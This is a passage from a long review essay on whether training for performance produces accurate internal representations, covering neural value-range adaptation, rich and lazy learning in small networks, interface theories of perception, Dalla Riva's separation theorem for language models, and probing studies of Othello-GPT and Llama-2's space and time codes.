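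Electrical stimulation provides some causal evidence for this account. A weak current through the orbitofrontal cortex during a choice pushes the monkey towards the juice with the wider range of values. Firing rises less steeply with value for that juice, so if the current adds about as many spikes for both juices, each extra spike should count for more value for the juice with the wider range.

Early work didn't establish whether neurons adapted to the whole range of values or only to its maximum. Conen and Padoa-Schioppa (2019), in *Partial adaptation to the value range in the macaque orbitofrontal cortex*, recorded from two monkeys in sessions with two blocks of trials, each using its own range of values. The neurons adapted to both the minimum and the maximum, but only partially, so the lowest firing rate was higher in some ranges than in others. In a simulated decision circuit, this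 made choices more variable and reduced the expected payoff.

Partial adaptation also preserves more information about absolute value than full adaptation does. Suppose a code responds to an offer of value v with the average of v/10 and v's position in the current range, scaled from 0 to 1. The best offer gets a response of 0.6 in a range from 0 to 2 and 1 in a range from 0 to 10. A fully adapted code would give both offers the same response. The partly adapted code is still ambiguous, because an offer of 6 in the wider range also gets 0.6.

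Brain scans suggest that people's value signals adapt too. In *BOLD Subjective Value Signals Exhibit Robust Range Adaptation*, participants chose between a fixed immediate payment and delayed payments whose values covered either a narrow or a wide range. Signals in several regions, including the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, were consistent with range adaptation. But scans average over many neurons, so they can't distinguish a change in each cell's slope from a change in which cells respond.

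Choices don't always stay constant while the neurons adapt. In *Adaptation of utility functions to reward distribution in rhesus monkeys*, the monkeys' scales of subjective value, inferred from their choices, shifted with the distribution of rewards. So any correction the decision circuit makes is incomplete in at least some tasks.

### Rich and lazy learning

Rescaling preserves the quantity that matters to the task. In small artificial networks, the size of the weights before training partly determines what happens to quantities that don't matter, as a simple linear network shows.

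Let x be a relevant input and z an irrelevant one, independent of each other and each with mean 0 and variance 1. The hidden layer computes **h** = **w**x + **u**z, the output is **v** · **h**, and the target is x. Half the mean squared error is then

L = ½(1 − **v** · **w**)² + ½(**v** · **u**)².

Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights at each step in the direction that reduces L fastest. For the weights that carry z, this direction is −(**v** · **u**)**v**. Training therefore removes only the part of **u** along **v**, which is the part that reaches the output. Once **v** · **u** is zero, the gradient for these weights is also zero, so reducing the error does not shrink the rest of **u**.

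If the initial weights are large, the hidden layer starts with strong signals for both inputs, x and z. Small adjustments are then enough to make the output follow x, and the signal for z remains in the hidden layer. If the initial weights are small, the signal for x has to grow for the network to learn the task, while the signal for z stays weak. Neither result requires noise or a limit on capacity.

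Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield (2022), in *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents*, review these two regimes. Lazy learning occurs when the initial weights are large. The hidden layer hardly changes, and training mostly adjusts the readout. Rich learning occurs when the initial weights are small, and the hidden layer develops a structure that suits the task. Rich learning is slower, but its simpler codes tend to generalise better and resist noise. Lazy learning keeps many combinations of features available, so a readout can quickly learn a new rule.

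One task uses pictures of trees that vary in their number of leaves and branches. In one imaginary garden, only leafiness determines whether a tree will grow, and in the other, only branchiness does. For networks, the experimenters replaced each tree with a blob at one of five horizontal and five vertical positions. Lazy networks kept the five-by-five grid in their hidden layer. Rich networks compressed the irrelevant direction in each context and represented the two relevant directions at right angles to each other, which reduces interference between the tasks.

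The same review reports scans of people who had learned the tree task. Activity in early visual cortex preserved the grid, while activity in parietal and prefrontal areas resembled the rich networks' compressed code. The preserved grid is in tension with Schaffner and colleagues' claim that goals change codes at the earliest stages, though both could be true, because a small shift of precision could leave the grid intact. Together, the findings suggest that the brain suppresses irrelevant features mainly after the early visual areas.

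Attention could also explain the tree results. Participants knew which garden they were in and could have attended to the relevant feature, so the compressed pattern needn't come from a lasting change in connections. Recordings from single neurons are also mixed. In one experiment that Flesch and colleagues review, 29 per cent of monkeys' prefrontal neurons were active under only one of two ways of sorting pictures, and 2 per cent under both. In another, which tested memory, neurons represented nearly every possible combination of the relevant variables, as lazy learning would predict.

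### Noise and the cost of activity

In the linear network above, a penalty on activity would remove the irrelevant signal. Adding ½λ|**h**|² to the error for each input shrinks **u** at every step by an amount proportional to λ**u**, even when **u** has no effect on the output. In *Effects of noise and metabolic cost on cortical task representations*, Stroud, Wojcik and colleagues studied this effect in recurrent networks, whose units feed their activity back to one another over time.

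In their task, one of two colours appears first, and then a square or a diamond with thick or thin width joins it. One colour leads to reward only with the square, and the other only with the diamond. Width never affects the reward. Colour matters only once the shape has appeared, so a network could ignore it until then.

Stroud and colleagues trained 50-unit networks with five levels of noise and five levels of activity penalty, with ten networks for each combination. They then measured how well a linear decoder could recover colour before the shape appeared, and width while the shape was visible.

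| Noise | Activity cost | Early colour | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Strong | Strong |
| High | Low | Strong | Weak |
| Low | High | Strong | Weak |
| Medium | Medium | Weak | Weak |

All four kinds of network solved the task well, so we can't tell from performance alone which code a network uses. Networks never suppressed early colour more than width, presumably because the task required colour later. They also didn't remove either feature completely.

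In the networks with high noise, width became less decodable over training while the relevant features became more decodable. The noise level was constant, so the networks must have changed how strongly they represented width relative to the noise. Noise could still explain part of the pattern, because it makes any weak signal harder to decode even when the code doesn't change.

Each unit in these networks has an internal state and is active only when that state is above zero. In networks with medium noise and a medium penalty on activity, the early colour input tended to push the states below zero, which silenced the units and avoided the penalty. The states still differed between the two colours and affected the response once the shape appeared. A probe that read only the units' activity would therefore miss much of the information that the network was holding for later.

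Stroud and colleagues compared the networks with recordings of 376 prefrontal neurons from two monkeys, starting with the animals' first exposure to the task. From the first half of the sessions to the second, the reward-relevant combination of colour and shape became easier to decode, while width and early colour became harder to decode. The networks with medium noise and cost changed most like the neurons. Recording from the first exposure is a strength because it separates the effects of learning from features that the brain represented strongly all along.

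A general change in sensitivity can't easily explain why some features became more decodable and others less. Attention can explain this, because a monkey might stop attending to width after learning that width predicted nothing. The monkeys only watched the stimuli and received juice, without having to choose, so their behaviour can't show which features they used. Reviewers for *eLife*, which published the work, thought there was only incomplete evidence that the prefrontal cortex uses the same mechanism as the networks.

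### From small networks to large ones

In Stroud and colleagues' study, the networks with the least noise and the weakest penalty on activity kept both irrelevant features. These networks were the most similar to ordinary large networks, which usually have neither noise nor such a penalty. By that comparison, a large network should often retain information that its current task doesn't need, because nothing in training pushes it to remove that information.

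Rich learning complicates this expectation because it weakens irrelevant signals even without a penalty on activity. Many training methods also penalize large weights (weight decay), which in the linear example shrinks **u** just as an activity penalty does. But in a network without noise, a precise enough probe could still recover z from a very small **u**, provided that **u** and **w** point in different directions. High decodability in a large network is therefore compatible with strong compression.

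These experiments also used one task or a few closely related ones. A feature that is irrelevant to one task may be essential to another, so a network that performs many tasks is less able to suppress it.

Most of the changes in the artificial networks came from training on the new goal. A deployed language model's weights normally stay fixed between conversations, so any change in how it encodes a quantity must be computed from the context, much as value neurons adjust to the current range. The experimenters did not test this kind of rescaling in the small networks described here. They changed the payment rule, the noise or the cost, but never the range of values in a context while holding the weights fixed.

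## Does training for performance favour accurate representations?

Whether training for performance favours accurate representations depends largely on how many different tasks a single representation has to serve. Researchers have debated this question mostly in the context of evolution, with natural selection in place of training and reproductive success in place of a low training loss.

### Perception as an interface

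The psychologist Donald Hoffman and colleagues argue that natural selection favours perceptions that reflect how useful things are to an organism, even if those perceptions misrepresent the world. They call this the interface theory of perception, after the computer desktop, whose icons are useful because they hide how the disk stores files. The strongest version of the theory is that even space and time may be part of the interface rather than the world.

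*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the argument with a frog that lays its eggs in brackish pools. The eggs die if the water is too salty or not salty enough. For laying eggs, the frog gains nothing by distinguishing a pool above the ideal saltiness from one equally far below it. If it has only a few percepts, it does better to use them to represent how suitable a pool is than how salty it is.

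Hoffman and colleagues supported the argument with evolutionary simulations. In this kind of simulation, a resource comes in 11 amounts, with payoffs such as 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0, and an agent sees each amount as either red or green. If it sees amounts 4 to 8 as green and the rest as red, a green item is worth 17.6 on average and a red one only 4. If the colours must instead follow the order of the amounts, with red below some cut-off and green above it, a green item is worth at most 12.5 on average. Agents with the payoff-tuned code therefore collect more and leave more offspring. In the original simulations, agents with order-preserving codes almost always died out.

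The fitness-beats-truth theorem generalises this result. According to Dalla Riva's *Between Interface and Truth* (2026), it shows that codes tuned to payoff outcompete faithful codes in such evolutionary games under broad conditions. Prakash and colleagues added in 2020 that the probability that a payoff function preserves the order of the world's states approaches zero as the number of states grows. For example, there are about 40 million ways to assign 11 different payoffs to 11 amounts of salt, and in only one of them does every increase in the amount raise the payoff. However, this count treats every assignment as equally likely. Similar amounts of salt usually have similar effects, so a realistic payoff might rise and fall once, but it wouldn't vary randomly from one amount to the next.

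The payoff-tuned code's advantage also depends on the shortage of colours. An agent with 11 colours could distinguish all the amounts, learn the payoff of each and choose the best item every time. Dalla Riva makes the same point about estimating a single payoff, where a code that keeps every state apart is as error-free as one that merges states with equal payoffs. With enough capacity, selection for one task doesn't favour accurate codes, and it penalises them only if making extra distinctions is itself a disadvantage.

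### Payoffs that rise and then fall

Hoffman and colleagues rely on payoffs that rise and then fall as the amount of a resource increases, as with salt and water. In a 2015 reply, Anderson argued that such payoffs are a reason for perception to track the actual amount. An animal can correct an imbalance during its lifetime, but only if it perceives whether it has too much or too little, and a code tuned to payoff can represent both the same way. Anderson concluded that the perceived amount should rise with the true amount, and that the animal should represent separately how good that amount is.

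In the simulations, the only task is to judge whether the current level is acceptable. This reply adds a second task, in which the animal must also judge whether the level is above or below the ideal. A code that merges both extremes is enough for the first judgment but useless for the second.

Correcting an imbalance doesn't by itself require a code that keeps order, though. An animal could use four unrelated percepts for four levels of salt and learn the right response to each. An ordered code might have the separate advantage of being easier to learn from or to extend to new levels.

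### Many goals and one perceptual system

Berke and colleagues tested what happens when the number of tasks grows. They kept the 11 amounts and the two colours but gave agents several payoff functions. Each function was a randomly chosen hump, and they discarded any that only rose or only fell, because tuning to those would trivially preserve the order of the amounts. In each of 100 rounds per generation, an agent saw between 2 and 11 of the amounts, knew which payoff function applied and picked an item of the colour with the higher expected payoff. Its choice could depend on the current payoff function, but its assignment of colours to amounts was fixed for life.

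Each simulation started with 1,000 agents with random codes. Agents reproduced in proportion to their total payoff, and each of the 11 colour assignments in an offspring's code had a 0.1 per cent chance of switching. Berke and colleagues called a code veridical if all the amounts assigned one colour were smaller than all the amounts assigned the other. Only about 1 per cent of possible codes meet this definition, so neither the starting population nor the mutations favoured them.

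With one payoff function, a veridical code was the most common code at the end of 8 per cent of simulations. Most of these cases were accidental, because the payoff happened to be higher towards one end of the range. The proportion rose to 12 per cent with five payoff functions, more than half with 200 and 97 per cent with 2,000. With 2,000 functions, 82 per cent of all agents split the range as evenly as possible, into one group of five amounts and one of six.

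A second set of simulations showed that the variety of tasks matters as well as their number. With only two payoff functions, a veridical code won every time when they overlapped by about 10 per cent, 91 per cent of the time when they overlapped by about 50 per cent, and only 10 per cent of the time when they overlapped almost completely. Many of the random payoff functions in the earlier simulations were similar, so this pressure may be stronger than the need for hundreds of tasks suggests.

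The winning codes are accurate in a limited sense, because they preserve the order of the amounts but merge all 11 into two classes. By Pohl and colleagues' sensitivity measure, an even split carries only about 29 per cent of the information about the amount. The simulations therefore show that many goals can favour a code that preserves order, but they could not show whether selection favours fine distinctions, because no agent had enough colours to make them.

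The result also depends on smooth payoffs, meaning that neighbouring amounts have similar payoffs under most goals. An agent then loses least by giving neighbouring amounts the same colour, which produces an ordered code. Berke and colleagues acknowledge that they would expect no preference for ordered codes if payoffs varied erratically from one amount to the next.

Finally, the argument assumes that perception doesn't change with the goal. If it did, each goal could have its own interface, and the single-task argument would apply to each separately. Berke and colleagues say their conclusion depends on this assumption, which psychologists dispute. The experiments in which people's precision shifted after training for reward suggest that perception is at least partly adjustable.

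### The distinctions that an optimal code must keep

In 2012, Hoffman and Singh doubted that having more goals would make perception more accurate, and they called for mathematical models of the question. Dalla Riva provides one, with a finite set of world states, each with a probability, and a code that assigns a symbol to every state. A task f gives each state w a number f(w), which the system has to estimate from the symbol alone. The code is the same for all tasks, but the system can use the symbols differently for each task.

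The best estimate for a given symbol is the average of f over the states that share it, so the expected squared error of a code is

R = Σₓ π(x) · E[Var(f | x)],

where π(x) is the total probability of the states with symbol x, Var(f | x) is the variance of f among those states, and E averages over the tasks. No term in this sum can be negative. The error is therefore zero only if every task that occurs with positive probability has the same value for all the states that share a symbol. In other words, a code is free of error if and only if it never merges two states that the tasks separate.

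Anderson's salt example shows how this works. Suppose there are four equally likely salt levels and two equally frequent tasks. Task A is to judge whether the level is acceptable, and task B is to judge whether it is above the ideal.

| Salt level | Task A | Task B | Two-symbol code fitted to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far too low | 0 | 0 | x |
| Slightly low | 1 | 0 | y |
| Slightly high | 1 | 1 | y |
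| Far too high | 0 | 1 | x |

The two-symbol code has no error on task A. On task B, each symbol covers one state with the value 0 and one with the value 1, so the best estimate is always 0.5 and the squared error is always 0.25. The average error over both tasks is 0.125. Any two of the four levels differ on at least one task, so only a code with four symbols can remove the error.

The example also shows that a code can be accurate in this sense without preserving the order of the levels. A two-symbol code fitted to task B would preserve the order, because it would merge the two low levels and merge the two high levels. Yet its average error is 0.125, the same as that of the code that merges the extremes. Four symbols can be assigned to the four levels in 24 ways. All 24 have zero error, but only two run in order, one upwards and one downwards.

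The theorem allows an error-free code to keep more distinctions than the tasks require, so it is weaker than Dalla Riva's frequent description of the result as selection for "exactly" the required distinctions. A frog that noticed the colour of the water as well as its saltiness would make no more errors than one that noticed only the saltiness. Irrelevant distinctions are at a disadvantage only if they are penalised. In the salt example, task A alone requires one bit of information about the state, and both tasks together require two. If each additional bit is penalised, the best error-free code keeps only the required distinctions.

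When there are too few symbols to make every required distinction, the best code merges the states that differ least on the tasks. Dalla Riva measures the difference between two states v and w as the average of (f(v) − f(w))² over the tasks f, so frequent tasks and large differences count for more. The codes in the simulations by Berke and colleagues were ordered because neighbouring amounts differed least on the tasks.

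### Weak pressure and low error

A code must keep even a rarely needed distinction to reach zero error, but losing it may raise the average error very little. If task B made up 1 per cent of the tasks instead of half, the code fitted to task A would have an average error of only 0.0025. To preserve the distinction, selection would have to favour the better code strongly enough to outweigh the mutations that keep producing worse ones.

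Dalla Riva simulated this competition with 11 states, 11 symbols and populations of 500. The tasks came from six families that differed in how strongly they separated the most similar pair of states. In the family with the strongest separation, where the average squared difference for that pair was about 1, around 63 per cent of the final population distinguished all 11 states. That share was around 17 per cent in a family where the difference was about 0.22, and close to zero in the other four. A random assignment of symbols would distinguish all 11 states about once in 7,000 tries.

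The number of tasks that agents faced per generation made little difference within a family. Berke and colleagues, whose results seem to conflict with this, varied the size of the pool from which the payoff functions came, whereas Dalla Riva varied how many tasks agents sampled from a fixed distribution. Sampling more tasks from the same distribution doesn't help to distinguish states that have the same payoff in every task it contains.

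The average error was nearly the same in all six families, and it was highest in the family with the most accurate codes. Where the tasks barely separated some states, agents could merge those states with almost no increase in error, so error was low across the whole population. When all the states differed strongly, a minority of agents had a mutation that merged two of them, and those agents made large errors. Good performance is therefore weak evidence that a system represents every distinction its tasks involve.

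Dalla Riva's *Between Interface and Truth* is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, according to the server that hosts it. *Task Ecologies*, a preprint by the same author, applies the same framework to language models. The proof of the central theorem is only a few lines long, so readers can check it themselves. The results on how populations evolve have longer proofs, and they and the simulations call for more caution until other researchers have checked them.

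### From evolving perception to next-token prediction

In Dalla Riva's version of the theory for language models, each task is to predict the next token (a word or word fragment) in a given context. The correct answer is the probability distribution of that token, which may depend on the state of the world. For example, the likely next word in "The museum was closed, so they" depends on whether the people described had another plan.

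The training loss is the average of −log₂ q, where q is the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came next. Even a model that knew the state of the world would have some loss, because the next token is partly random. Merging states adds to this minimum. If several states share a code, the best prediction is a mixture of their next-token distributions, weighted by the probabilities of the states. The additional loss is

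excess = E[ Σₓ π(x) · JSₓ ],

where E averages over contexts and JSₓ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence of the distributions that share the code x. This divergence is the entropy of the mixture minus the average entropy of the individual distributions. It is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The excess loss therefore vanishes under the same condition as before, when the code merges only states that lead to the same predictions in the training contexts.

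Suppose two equally likely states lead to the same predictions in 90 per cent of contexts. In the other 10 per cent, one of two tokens comes next, and the first token has a probability of 0.9 in one state and 0.1 in the other. A model that distinguishes the states has an average loss of 0.469 bits in these contexts, the entropy of a 90–10 split. A model that merges them can only give each token a probability of 0.5, so its loss is 1 bit. Merging the states therefore adds 0.531 bits to the loss in these contexts, or about 0.053 bits per token averaged over all contexts.

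Even this small average loss can produce a consistent pressure, because a model makes so many predictions in training. A distinction that matters in one context in 10,000 would reduce the average loss by only 0.00005 bits per token. According to the theorem, a model needs both distinctions to reach the lowest possible loss, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a model.

Dalla Riva defines a state's code by the model's predictions, not its activations. Two states are merged, meaning they share a code, if the model gives the same predictions for text about either state in almost every context. A real network computes with continuous numbers, so its predictions for two different texts will almost never be exactly the same. Researchers therefore have to choose how small a difference in predictions counts as merging, which makes the theorem's yes-or-no condition a matter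 of degree.

The theorem assumes that the model makes the best possible use of whatever its code preserves. *Task Ecologies* treats any failure to do so as a separate loss, the decoding gap. If a model preserves the relevant distinction but can't use it in a single pass, writing out intermediate steps may help. If the distinction is absent from its behaviour in every context, no prompt can restore it while the weights stay fixed. A model that preserves a distinction could still output misleading text about it.

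### Two predicted failures

The theory predicts that models will lose distinctions that training rewards only weakly. To show this, Dalla Riva adds a penalty of β for each bit of information that the code carries about the state. Splitting a merged group in two is then worthwhile only if

E[JS] > β · h(λ),

where λ is the share of the group's probability that falls on one side of the split, and h(λ) is the entropy of that split. For two equally likely states, h(λ) is 1 bit. With β = 0.01, a model should keep the distinction worth 0.053 bits per token. If the states differed in 1 per cent of contexts instead of 10 per cent, the distinction would be worth only 0.0053 bits, and the model should merge them.

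Ordinary training has no such penalty on information. Weight decay and learning dynamics may favour simple solutions, as they did in the previous section's small networks, but Dalla Riva does not prove that they follow this formula. The prediction about which distinctions disappear first depends on the assumption that they do.

The theory also predicts failures when deployment requires distinctions that training did not. Suppose two equally likely states never lead to different predictions in the training contexts, so the model merges them without increasing its training loss. If users then ask questions for which the difference matters in half of all contexts, with the same probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the model's excess loss rises to about 0.27 bits per token. No one could have predicted this increase from the training loss. Two models with equally good training losses could also answer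 such questions differently, because training doesn't determine their answers.

Further training can restore a missing distinction. Dalla Riva models post-training as a mixture of original and new tasks. Suppose two states have a separation score of 0.001 under the original tasks and 0.4 under the new ones, and a model needs a score of 0.01 to distinguish them reliably. The new tasks must then make up about 2.3 per cent of the mixture. In Dalla Riva's model, post-training never removes a distinction, because the original tasks remain in the mixture. When developers train only on new data, a model may lose distinctions it had before.

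### Checks in small transformers

Dalla Riva tested these ideas with very small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The "states of the world" were the languages in which aligned translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, Dante's *Commedia* and the *Communist Manifesto* were written. These texts are small enough to calculate the next-token frequencies in each language directly and compare every way of merging the languages.

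In these calculations, the excess loss matched the Jensen–Shannon formula exactly. This confirms that the algebra and code are correct, but it isn't evidence about trained networks, because the two quantities are equal by definition of the optimal prediction. The test of the information penalty told us more. As β increased, the best code merged languages in the order that the formula for single splits predicted, with no exceptions for the *Commedia* and one for the *Manifesto*. The exception is possible because the formula compares only one split or merger at a time. These results also came from calculated frequencies rather than trained networks.

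One experiment trained models on English, French and German text. Their loss was higher on Italian and Finnish, and higher still on a transcription of the Voynich manuscript, which is in an undeciphered script. The models also disagreed more with each other on the less familiar texts. Both results fit the prediction about deployment, but almost any theory of learning would predict that models do worse on unfamiliar languages. The experiment did not isolate particular cases that the models had learned to represent as the same.

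Dalla Riva trained networks on code in Lisp, a programming language that relies heavily on nested brackets, and varied how much of the training code kept its brackets. The test measured how much higher the networks' loss, or prediction error, was on code with shuffled brackets than on the same code with its brackets in place. The difference was close to zero (−0.002) for networks trained without brackets, 0.46 when 10 per cent of the code had them, and 0.78 when all of it did. The networks learned to distinguish balanced from unbalanced code through next-token prediction alone, without any labels.

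Dalla Riva also simulated selection among networks with different shares of bracketed code, copying those that did better on the test. The average share rose from 0.47 to 0.89 over 25 generations. The simulation is an analogy for developers keeping the models that score well on their benchmarks, and it shows that such selection can favour a distinction even when the benchmark isn't part of the training data. All of these tests measured the networks' predictions, so they don't show how the networks represented brackets internally.

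### What an agent's choices reveal

Good decision-making, like accurate prediction, can require information about the world. In 2024, Richens and Everitt proved a related theorem about agents that make decisions in changing environments. Each agent receives a description of every change and has to adapt its decision. If its decisions remain nearly optimal across a wide enough range of changes, an observer can use them to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the part of the environment that affects the agent's reward. This model specifies which variables influence which others, and how strongly.

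Richens and colleagues extended this approach in 2025 to agents that pursue many different goals in one environment. They showed how to recover the probability that an action in one state leads to another state. Suppose that an action succeeds with an unknown probability p and that the agent will try it 100 times. The observer asks the agent to choose between two goals, succeeding at most k times or succeeding more than k times. An agent that always chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve will switch goals when k is close to 100p. The observer can therefore estimate p to within about 0.01 by finding the value of k at which the agent switches.

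Estimates of these probabilities are more precise when the sequences of attempts are longer, and less precise when the agent sometimes chooses badly. The theorem does not extend to agents that consider only their next step, because their choices may reveal almost nothing about the probabilities. As in the theorems about perception, the variety and difficulty of the tasks determine how much information the agent must have.

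This result goes beyond distinctions, because an observer can calculate the numerical values of the probabilities. But the observer uses only the agent's behaviour, without examining any activations. A lookup table that listed the right choice for every goal would pass the same test, and Li and colleagues would see little point in calling it a world model. The theorem shows that the agent as a whole must contain the information, but not that any layer represents a probability in a form that a linear probe could read.

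### Do models converge on the same representation?

If accurate representations help with many tasks, different models might end up with similar ones. Huh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. As Dalla Riva summarises it, three pressures push models towards a shared statistical model of reality: they must perform many tasks, their capacity increases as they grow, and training favours simple solutions. The hypothesis concerns the geometry of the representations, so if one model places "cat" closer to "dog" than to "lorry", other capable models should too, even if their activations are entirely different.

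Gröger, Wen and Brbić challenged the strongest version of this hypothesis in 2026. They argued that much of the apparent similarity in overall geometry arises because model scale affects the measurements. The remaining similarity was local, meaning that an item tended to have the same nearest neighbours in different models. They called this the Aristotelian view.

Dalla Riva argues that the separation theorem reconciles the two positions. If two models both reach the lowest possible loss and use the simplest codes that allow it, they must merge the same states, but the distances between the other states can differ. This explains why overall distances might not match across models, but not why neighbours should stay the same, because you can know that four states are all distinct without knowing which two are closest. Dalla Riva proves that neighbours stay the same if the distances in a model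 are close enough to a target geometry, but whether trained networks come that close is an open problem.

Distances in a representation follow from the tasks in one special case. If every task is a random weighted sum of the same features, and the weights vary equally in all directions, a suitably chosen linear code has distances that match the differences in task values. The match generally fails when some directions matter more than others. Next-token prediction is far more complicated than this case.

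Models can also agree without being accurate. Two models trained on similar text can share its errors and omissions, and even complete agreement between them would not reveal a distinction missing from the text.

### The senses of accuracy involved

These results seem to contradict each other partly because they concern different senses of "accurate".

| Result | Main conditions | Sense of accuracy |
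|---|---|---|
| Fitness beats truth | One payoff, limited capacity | Neither distinctions nor order need survive |
| Berke and colleagues | Many smooth payoffs, two percepts | Order, but few distinctions |
| Dalla Riva on perception | Fixed code, enough capacity, lowest possible error | Distinctions that the tasks separate |
| Dalla Riva on language models | Fixed weights, lowest possible loss | Distinctions that affect predictions in training contexts |
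| Richens and colleagues | Near-optimal choices across many goals | Numerical probabilities, recoverable from behaviour |
| Platonic Representation Hypothesis | Capable models trained on varied tasks | Distances shared between models, or only neighbours according to its critics |

None of these results establishes that a code is the same in every context. The theory of perception assumes that the code stays fixed across tasks, because its argument depends on this. In the version for language models, only the weights are fixed. The activations for the same item can change with the surrounding text, and the theorem allows this as long as the predictions remain correct.

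For example, a network could represent the four salt levels as 0, 1, 2 and 3 in one kind of conversation and as 3, 2, 1 and 0 in another. Later layers also receive information about the conversation, so they could decode both codes correctly, and the network would have no excess loss. Within each conversation, the code would keep distinctions, order and distances. But a probe trained on the first kind of conversation and applied to the second would classify far too salty water as having far too little salt.

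## Do trained networks hold accurate board positions, maps and physical states?

A code can reverse its meaning from one context to another. In a network trained on the board game Othello, the code for black and white discs reverses with every move, which at first made an accurate representation look poor.

### A network that received only lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A list of the squares played therefore shows where the discs are, but working out their colours requires tracking every capture.

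Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move from such lists. It received 20 million games of random legal moves and no information about the board, the colours or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. When they chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent, so memorisation can't explain the model's accuracy.

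Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20 per cent of squares, not much better than the 27 per cent on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer were wrong on 1.7 per cent at the best layer, compared with about 26 per cent on the untrained network. They concluded that the network represented the board, but in an essentially nonlinear form.

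To test whether the network used this representation, they edited its activations until the probe's output for one square changed to a different state. They then ran the remaining layers and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed. The average was 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits also worked for boards that no legal game can reach, with an average of 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. The network had never received a game that led to such a board, so it must have been computing moves from something like the board itself.

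### "Mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on the same network to predict whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of its colour. Probes for "mine", "yours" or "empty" were right on up to 99.6 per cent of squares, while those for black, white or empty were right on only about 75 per cent.

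A short calculation explains the difference. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let t be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The colour c, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is then

c = m · t.

A linear probe can't multiply m and t. If both turns and both kinds of disc are equally common, and turn and kind of disc are independent, c has no correlation with either m or t, so no weighted sum of the two predicts the colour. A linear probe can still distinguish empty squares from occupied ones. About 53 per cent of the squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty, so a probe that made this distinction perfectly and guessed the colour of each disc would be right about 76 per cent of the time, which is close to what the linear probes for colour achieved.

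*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probes with a stricter baseline, the score achievable from where the discs were placed without working out any captures. The linear probe for black and white scored 74.5 per cent, below this baseline. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 98.6 per cent, which is 92 per cent of the way from the baseline to a perfect score.

The network's code distinguishes the three states of a square, but it labels discs relative to the player about to move, as "mine" or "yours" rather than black or white. (The three states have no natural order, so there is no order or distance for the code to preserve.) A linear probe trained to detect "black" using only positions where black was about to move would learn the code for "mine", so on white's turns it would classify white discs as black. The code for "black" changes with the turn because the network encodes "mine"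 the same way whichever color is moving. Little information is lost, because the number of moves played usually reveals whose turn it is.

Relative coordinates suit the task because whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player making it, so a single rule can serve both players. Nanda and colleagues also found that some attention heads, which carry information between positions in the move list, attend only to the current player's earlier moves or only to the opponent's.

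The linear code made interventions simpler. An opponent's disc could be turned into the player's own by adding the "mine" direction for that square to the activations at several layers. This edit left 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without it. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction left 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73. These results are strong evidence that the network uses the representation the probes found.

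### How complete is the board?

At 99.6 per cent accuracy per square, all 64 squares on a board would be right only about 77 per cent of the time if errors on different squares were independent.

The board representation also doesn't explain every prediction. From about the middle of the game, the network often reached the correct set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the probes needed to recover the complete board. Probe accuracy also fell towards the end of the game. Fewer squares are empty by then, and more of them are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough. Edits to the board representation still worked in the second half of games, with 0.11 errors instead of 1.99. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network combines several methods of finding legal moves.

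Later studies support the main result. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeats the experiment with seven kinds of language model, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and claims more direct evidence for an internal board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes follow-up work that found linear board codes even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) starts from the "mine" and "yours" code and looks for structure shared by the separate probes for each square.

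In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable result using what they call an inductive-bias probe. Unlike an ordinary probe, it retrains the network. They assigned each Othello board a 0 or a 1 at random, trained the network on a few examples and recorded its answers for other games. They repeated this with new random assignments. If the network generalises according to the board, two lists of moves that lead to the same board should get the same answer, and different boards should often get different answers.

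A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 out of 1 for treating identical boards alike, about the same as an untrained one. It scored 0.62 for treating different boards differently, lower than the untrained network's 0.84. Different boards were more likely to get the same answer if they allowed the same next moves. In another test, Vafa and colleagues retrained Mamba networks, a different type, to output the whole board. Even when the predicted board was wrong, it often allowed the same legal moves as the true board.

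This pattern suggests merging, since the networks treated some different boards alike when both allowed the same next moves. Those boards can lead to different legal moves later, but a transformer has access to the whole list of moves at each step and can work out the relevant details then. The result is compatible with the accurate linear probes, because a network could represent the board accurately and still learn a new task from other features. It is unclear how often the networks merge boards before retraining.

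### Maps and dates in language models

Language models train on text that describes many places and dates rather than a single board. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran news headlines and the names of places, people and works through Meta's Llama-2 models. They trained linear probes on the activations at the end of each one to predict its latitude and longitude or its date. The table gives forward R² for the smallest and largest models, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters.

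| Items | World quantity | 7 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | Latitude and longitude | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | Latitude and longitude | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | Latitude and longitude | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | Year of death | 0.785 | 0.835 |
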